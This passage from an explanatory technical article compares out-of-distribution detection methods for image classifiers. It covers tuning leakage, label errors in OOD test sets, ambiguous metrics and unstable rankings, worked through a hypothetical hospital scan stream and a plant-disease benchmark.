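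| Generalising across a shift | Which label is right after the shift? | Several labelled environments, or recent inputs | One of the known labels is still right | One input | Label | Only under assumptions about what stays constant |

Conformal p-values can limit the false alarm rate of any of the scores, but none of the guarantees covers how many cases of a new disease a method will catch.

### One stream of scans

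Suppose the hospital receives 10,000 scans, of which 9,900 are ordinary and 100 show an unknown disease. Its classifier mislabels 3% of the ordinary scans, or 297, and all of the other 100. The next table shows how each method might handle these scans. The detection rates are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that a detector's false alarms are unrelated to whether the classifier's label is right.

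| Method | Scans withheld | New-disease scans caught | Wrong labels issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0 | 0 | 397 |
| Outlier exposure, FPR95 of 20% | 575 | 80 | 302 |
| Generative score, FPR95 of 60% | 535 | 40 | 342 |
| Selective classifier | 1,000 | 30 | 147 |
| Shift test | 0 | 0 | 397 |
| Adaptation to the shift | 0 | 0 | 298 |

At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, both detectors falsely flag 5% of the 9,900 ordinary scans, or 495, however good their scores are. About 14% of the scans that outlier exposure flags show the new disease, compared with 7% for the generative score. Even a detector that caught all 100 cases of the disease would flag 595 scans, 83% of them ordinary.

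The selective classifier withholds 220 ordinary scans that it would have mislabelled, 750 ordinary scans that it would have labelled correctly, and 30 scans that show the new disease. It gives the fewest wrong labels but misses most of the scans that show the disease.

The shift test returns one p-value for the whole stream. With 10,000 reference scans, KS tests on the classifier's three outputs reject only if the gap on at least one output exceeds about 0.022. A disease in 1% of scans can't create a gap above 0.01, so the test would usually miss it. Detecting even a 0.01 gap would require about 48,000 scans in each sample.

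Adaptation might lower the error rate on ordinary scans from 3% to 2%, which leaves 198 errors. The adapted model still gives each of the 100 new-disease scans one of its three labels.

### Unequal information

Even methods from the same family may use different information. ODIN, for example, divides the logits by a temperature and slightly alters the input before computing MSP. Its developers tuned the temperature and the size of the alteration separately for each OOD test set, and Lee and colleagues tuned their GAN the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues tuned outlier exposure without using the test data, and they called their results "not directly comparable" with those of either method.

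*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) measured how much such tuning can change a comparison. It tested detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD image datasets. The detectors included ODIN and the paper's own method, POD, which uses an input's average squared distance to stored examples of the nearest class. ODIN had a higher AUROC than POD on 4 of the 16 pairs with standard settings, and on 8 when its settings were chosen using OOD samples. The two methods would therefore look equal in a paper that tuned ODIN this way, but POD would look better in one that didn't.

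### Leakage from auxiliary outliers

A network trained with outlier exposure can also learn about the test data from the auxiliary outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the outliers and test data disjoint, but a network can still learn to recognise a source that both share. When they used images distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other OOD inputs. Its detection results would have looked excellent if the test images had contained the same noise.

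*Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) uses a stricter protocol. It draws on 158 time-series datasets, such as heart recordings and motion-sensor readings, from two public archives, UCR (one channel per recording) and UEA (several channels). Each dataset serves in turn as the ID data. Datasets with the same type of signal are near OOD, and all others are far OOD. For tests on near OOD data, the training outliers are all far OOD, and vice versa. Lunardi and colleagues say that the original method permits overlap between training and test outliers, but Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly required the two to be disjoint. The new protocol adds a separation by type of signal.

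Under this protocol, outlier exposure made MSP worse. It raised FPR95 on near OOD data from 67.0% to 72.6% for UCR and from 62.5% to 76.1% for UEA. MSP hardly worked on these data even without outlier exposure (its AUROC was about 55%), so the result may not carry over to images. Lunardi and colleagues' method, which measures distances in feature space, improved a little with far outliers. Its FPR95 on near OOD data fell from 12.9% to 12.6% for UCR and from 6.1% to 4.9% for UEA. Near outliers were less useful. For UEA, they raised FPR95 on far OOD data from 3.3% to 4.2%, although mixing the outliers with ID data lowered it to 3.0%.

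The protocol itself may make some OOD recordings easier to detect. To feed every dataset to the same network, Lunardi and colleagues stretch or shrink each OOD recording to the length of the ID recordings, and they copy or drop channels until the number matches. A detector might then easily reject a recording because it has two identical channels, regardless of its original signal.

### Pretraining on the test classes

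A network's pretraining data may include the OOD classes. The images in ImageNet-OOD, for example, come from ImageNet-21K, a common pretraining dataset. A network pretrained on all of ImageNet-21K has learned labels for ImageNet-OOD's classes and has probably trained on the same images. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem when measuring how similar two images look by using a network trained on PASS, a dataset designed to replace ImageNet.

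*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) found that pretraining on larger datasets generally helps detection, especially for scores that use the features before the logits, and that the type of pretraining matters a lot. A larger dataset may teach better features in general, or it may simply contain more of the OOD classes. One could separate these explanations by pretraining a network twice, once with the OOD classes and once without, and comparing the results.

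The hospital can use any pretrained network, but no pretraining dataset includes examples of a disease that doesn't exist yet. A test on classes from the pretraining data would overstate how well the network will detect that disease.

### Errors in the test sets

Many OOD test sets contain in-distribution (ID) inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each OOD dataset commonly used with ImageNet-1K. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any ImageNet-1K class, even in the background.

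| OOD dataset | Share of images with an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard set | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some errors come from the choice of classes. For instance, Places includes hayfields, and "hay" is an ImageNet-1K class. Other errors are incidental, such as an airplane in a picture labelled "sky". Checking class names can prevent only the first kind.

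If a share c of the test set is really ID, a detector's measured FPR95 is

(1 − c) f + c g

where f is the share of true OOD images that it accepts and g is the share of mislabelled ID images that it accepts. A perfect detector has f = 0 and g of about 95%, so on Places it would score about 57%, which looks terrible.

The errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that 60 of 100 test images labelled OOD contain an ID object and the other 40 are truly OOD. A strong detector accepts 57 of the 60 and 2 of the 40, for a measured FPR95 of 59%. A weak detector accepts 30 and 12, for 42%, and appears better because it fails to recognise half of the ID objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues found real cases of this. A large vision transformer was confident about a photograph of a flying fox because it recognised the oranges in the background, and this counted as an error. A smaller network predicted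 "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a correct OOD detection.

Removing the faulty images from Species lowered the transformer's FPR95 by 25.6% with MSP and 33.2% with the Mahalanobis score, so the original test had understated the difference between the two scores. Over 85% of one strong detector's apparent misses on Species were images that contained ID objects.

Such errors also weaken some of the evidence against uncertainty scores. Li and colleagues found that these scores performed at about chance on the "striped" class of Textures, which they present as an example of OOD images that models label confidently. But Bitterwolf and colleagues note that pictures in this class often show zebras, an ImageNet-1K class, so some of that confidence may be justified.

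Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images from 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and removed any with a visible ID object. This makes the score easier to interpret, but it also excludes some inputs that the hospital would want to catch. For example, a patient with the new disease may also have pneumonia, and NINCO's rule would drop that patient's scan because "pneumonia" is a correct label for it.

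### New classes or new styles

Even on a test set with no ID objects, a detector may score well by responding to how the images were made. Yang and colleagues compared ImageNet-OOD, which has new classes in the usual style, with ImageNet-R, which has known classes as paintings, cartoons and other renditions. They divided each dataset into 100 groups by visual distance from ImageNet-1K. At equal distances, newer scores such as energy were better at detecting the renditions than the new classes. Some detectors responded strongly to covariate shift even when the network was untrained.

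Newer scores can gain AUROC without getting better at recognising OOD images. AUROC compares OOD inputs with all ID inputs, including those the classifier gets wrong. Suppose 80% of ID images are classified correctly, and a score separates these from OOD images with an AUROC of 85%. If it separates the misclassified ones from OOD images with an AUROC of 50%, the overall AUROC is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 50 = 78%. Another score might rate misclassified ID images as more normal, raising the 50% to 65%. The overall AUROC is then 81%, although the score is no better at separating correctly classified images from OOD images. A hospital that wants to catch misdiagnoses would be worse off with the second score, because it is less likely to flag them.

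ImageNet-OOD and NINCO were both designed to be clean, but they cover very different classes. Yang and colleagues removed all living things from ImageNet-OOD because ImageNet's biological categories overlap in confusing ways, whereas most of NINCO's classes are species. Yang and colleagues also object that datasets like NINCO, which take images from outside ImageNet, may introduce hidden covariate shift. Bitterwolf and colleagues worry instead that images from ImageNet-21K classes contain ID objects. ImageNet-OOD's final check for mislabelled images took six hours, which is less than a second per image if one person looked at them all, so it may have missed small objects in the background.

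### Conflicting measures

FPR95 can mean different things in different papers. Li and colleagues count accepted OOD inputs, while Hendrycks and colleagues count false alarms. The two definitions can rank the same detectors in opposite orders.

Suppose two detectors both give ID inputs scores that follow N(0, 1). Detector A gives OOD inputs a mean score of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while Detector B gives them a mean of 4 with a standard deviation of 2.

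| Detector | AUROC | OOD accepted at 95% ID acceptance | ID flagged at 95% OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.3% | 24% | 12% |
| B | 96.3% | 12% | 24% |

A and B have the same AUROC, but their error counts differ on the hospital's stream. If each method's threshold is set to allow 495 false alarms, A misses 24 cases of the new disease and B misses 12. If each threshold is set to miss only 5 cases, A gives about 1,180 false alarms and B about 2,370.

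The name "false positive rate" is ambiguous unless a paper states which class is positive. Hendrycks and colleagues treat out-of-distribution inputs as the positive class. Tajwar and colleagues point out that their own paper does the reverse, so they call Hendrycks and colleagues' measure FNR@95, for false negative rate.

AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, depends on the proportion of OOD inputs in the test, because precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend AUPR when anomalies are rare, and they used one OOD input for every five ID inputs. At that ratio, a detector that catches 80% of OOD inputs and flags 5% of ID inputs has a precision of 76%. The same detector's precision is 94% with equal numbers of each and 14% on the hospital's stream.

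The AUPR baseline, set by random guessing, also changes, from about 17% in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests to 1% on the hospital's stream. Outlier exposure raised AUPR for CIFAR-100 from 30.1% to 58.2%, but the hospital can't infer from this what AUPR to expect at its own ratio.

### Rankings that change with the data

Even a standard set of tests may not settle which methods are best. Tajwar and colleagues trained the same network on three ID datasets and tested each on several OOD datasets. No method won on all 16 dataset pairs. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 12 pairs with the full training data, but on only 3 with a tenth of it. They attribute the drop to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate.

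Two small constructed examples illustrate that the disagreement between methods isn't an accident of implementation. In the first, the OOD points lie far from all the ID data and from the boundary between the classes. The classifier is extremely confident about them, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie near the boundary, close to a few stray ID points, and MSP reaches 100% while the distance score reaches only 32.5%.

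OpenOOD v1.5, a larger comparison by Zhang and colleagues, had no overall winner either. Using standard datasets makes scores easier to compare, but it doesn't establish whether a ranking will hold for another classifier.

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (de la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo et al., 2026) compares seven zero-shot detectors on 17 ID datasets. These detectors use a vision-language model such as CLIP and need only the names of the ID classes. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. In a separate comparison using three vision-language models, the best detector changed with the model in 7 of 13 settings, and most of the wins were not statistical ties.

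Many of the reversals in the methods' rankings have been traced to two properties of an image's similarities to the class names. Level is the highest similarity, and sharpness is the highest similarity minus the average. Suppose a classifier of three bird species gives a bird similarities of 0.34, 0.32 and 0.32, and gives a car 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15. The bird has the higher level (0.34 against 0.20), so level ranks the two correctly. But the car has the higher sharpness (0.033 against 0.013), because its highest similarity exceeds the others by more. A softmax responds only to differences between similarities, so it discards the level. When the ID data was a dataset of 200 bird species, a softmax score had an FPR95 of 23%, compared with 2% for the highest similarity. On ImageNet-1K, sharpness was more informative than level.

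Jiang and colleagues' method of adding negative labels had mixed results. It lowered FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and by 38.4 points on handwritten digits. About nine-tenths of the negative labels it selected were the same for all these datasets, so the list hardly adapted to the task.

De la Jara and colleagues propose accepting an image only if its level, sharpness and original score are all normal for ID data. This lowered the average FPR95 of the softmax score from 42.6% to 30.5%. But the method needs a sample of ID images to establish what is normal. The original detectors didn't need one, so part of the gain may come from the extra information.

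The problem extends beyond images and neural networks. In *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) ran seven simple anomaly detectors on 690 datasets, then varied the choice of datasets, the settings, the random seed and the evaluation measure. Five of the seven algorithms each came first in more than 10% of the 1,016 variations. If an algorithm wins in 10% of variations, a researcher who tries eight variations at random has a 57% chance of finding at least one in which it wins.

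The choice of datasets and settings affected the rankings most. Random seeds made almost no difference, and switching between AUROC and AUPR made only a little. Selecting favorable datasets and settings could not make every algorithm come first, since one of the seven never did and another did only once. Klüttermann and colleagues recommend at least 200 datasets for a reliable ranking, but most of the image detectors described above were tested on a dozen pairs or fewer.

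### A comparison on plant diseases

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compares several families of methods on a task much closer to the hospital's. The ID data are 15,675 photographs of apple leaves that are either healthy or have one of four diseases. The OOD data are photographs of cars, textures and flowers. The auxiliary outliers are 1,600 images from ImageNet-O. All figures in the table are percentages, and accuracy gives each leaf class equal weight.

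| Method | Auxiliary outliers | Accuracy | FPR95, cars | FPR95, textures | FPR95, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | 93.4 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Separate yes/no output per class | None | 94.2 | 90.4 | 66.0 | 74.5 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 93.6 | 55.1 | 27.6 | 84.7 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Yes | 92.3 | 30.6 | 23.1 | 21.2 |
| WOODS | Yes, mixed with unlabelled leaves | 91.6 | 85.8 | 59.7 | 84.7 |
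| Outlier class | Yes | 94.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The outlier class, outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning all train on the same 1,600 images, labelled as outliers. Shah nevertheless treats the outlier class as an upper bound because it uses labelled OOD data, and names energy fine-tuning as the best practical method. The methods were also trained differently. The network with an outlier class started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, while the others started from the finished leaf classifier, and outlier exposure used a much lower learning rate. In Shah's results, the outlier class and outlier exposure differ by 85 points on flowers, but when Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues compared the two under one training schedule, the average difference was negligible. The training is therefore a more likely explanation for Shah's gap than the design of the methods.

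WOODS was also sensitive to its settings. With Shah's initial choices, the penalty on unlabelled data grew until validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah then lowered a learning rate, relaxed a constraint and capped the penalty, which the original method doesn't do. A researcher who stopped tuning earlier would have reported a much worse result for the same method.

The outlier class's near-perfect scores also call for caution. Every outlier and every OOD test image comes from outside the leaf dataset, so the network may have learned to recognise that dataset's close-up photographs. A new leaf disease photographed in the same orchard would be a harder and more useful test. Cars were also about as hard to reject as flowers for most methods, although a person would call cars far OOD.

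Such comparisons can easily mislead. Without fine-tuning, the energy score's AUROC is 3.4 points higher than MSP's on cars, 0.2 higher on textures and 1.1 lower on flowers, yet Shah calls the score a meaningful improvement on MSP. For MSP on flowers, Shah gives an AUROC of 0.415 in the results table but 0.58 in the text. These add up to almost 1, as they would if one calculation had reversed the sign of the score. Shah also defines FPR95 as the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but doesn't state which class is positive.

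### Scoring everything by risk and coverage

In 2023, Jaeger and colleagues proposed scoring all such methods by the area under the risk–coverage curve, counting any answer to an input from a new class as wrong. Yang and colleagues call this approach failure detection and report that none of the papers that adopted it, including Jaeger and colleagues', found a newer detector better than MSP.

A detector can be scored together with its classifier, on whether it rejects the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. It then gets no credit for rejecting a blurry photograph that the classifier labels correctly. If outlier exposure makes the classifier less accurate, that counts against the method, whereas AUROC for detection doesn't measure that loss.

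A single measure of risk doesn't show which errors remain. In the stream of 10,000 scans, the selective classifier gets 147 of its 9,000 answers wrong, a selective risk of 1.6%. The classifier with outlier exposure gets 302 of its 9,425 answers wrong, or 3.2%. The selective classifier is clearly better by this measure, but it catches 30 cases of the new disease, while outlier exposure catches 80.

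The result also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 scans show it, and both systems keep the same detection and error rates. The selective risk is then about 8.7% for the selective classifier and 5.2% for outlier exposure, so the ranking reverses. Benchmark designers have to choose a ratio of OOD to ID inputs, and their choice can determine which method ranks higher.

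Risk and coverage can't measure how well a shift test works, because a p-value for a batch doesn't determine which inputs to decline. They measure the benefit of adapting a classifier, but they don't separate that benefit from the benefit of ranking inputs better.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would start every method from the same pretrained network and give each the same ID data and tuning effort. It would state what information about OOD inputs each method uses and rank methods only against others that use the same information, as De la Jara and colleagues do when they separate detectors that use an external word list from those that don't. It would also take auxiliary outliers from different sources than the test data and choose settings without looking at the test results.

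A fair comparison would use test data checked by hand for ID objects and report results for new classes and new styles separately. It would cover many ID datasets, since a detector that does well on one may fail on another, and report the worst case as well as the average. Shift tests would need their own comparison, with a fixed batch size and a fixed share of OOD inputs.

Comparing methods with different outputs also requires fixing the costs. Suppose a review by a radiologist costs 1 unit and a misdiagnosis of an ordinary scan costs 10. On the original stream, outlier exposure leads to 575 reviews, 282 misdiagnosed ordinary scans and 20 missed cases of the new disease. The selective classifier leads to 1,000 reviews, 77 misdiagnoses and 70 missed cases. If a missed case costs a units, the totals are

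outlier exposure: 575 + 2,820 + 20a
selective classifier: 1,000 + 770 + 70a

These are equal when a is 32.5. If missing the new disease is worse than that, for example because the disease is contagious, the hospital should choose outlier exposure. Otherwise it should choose the selective classifier.
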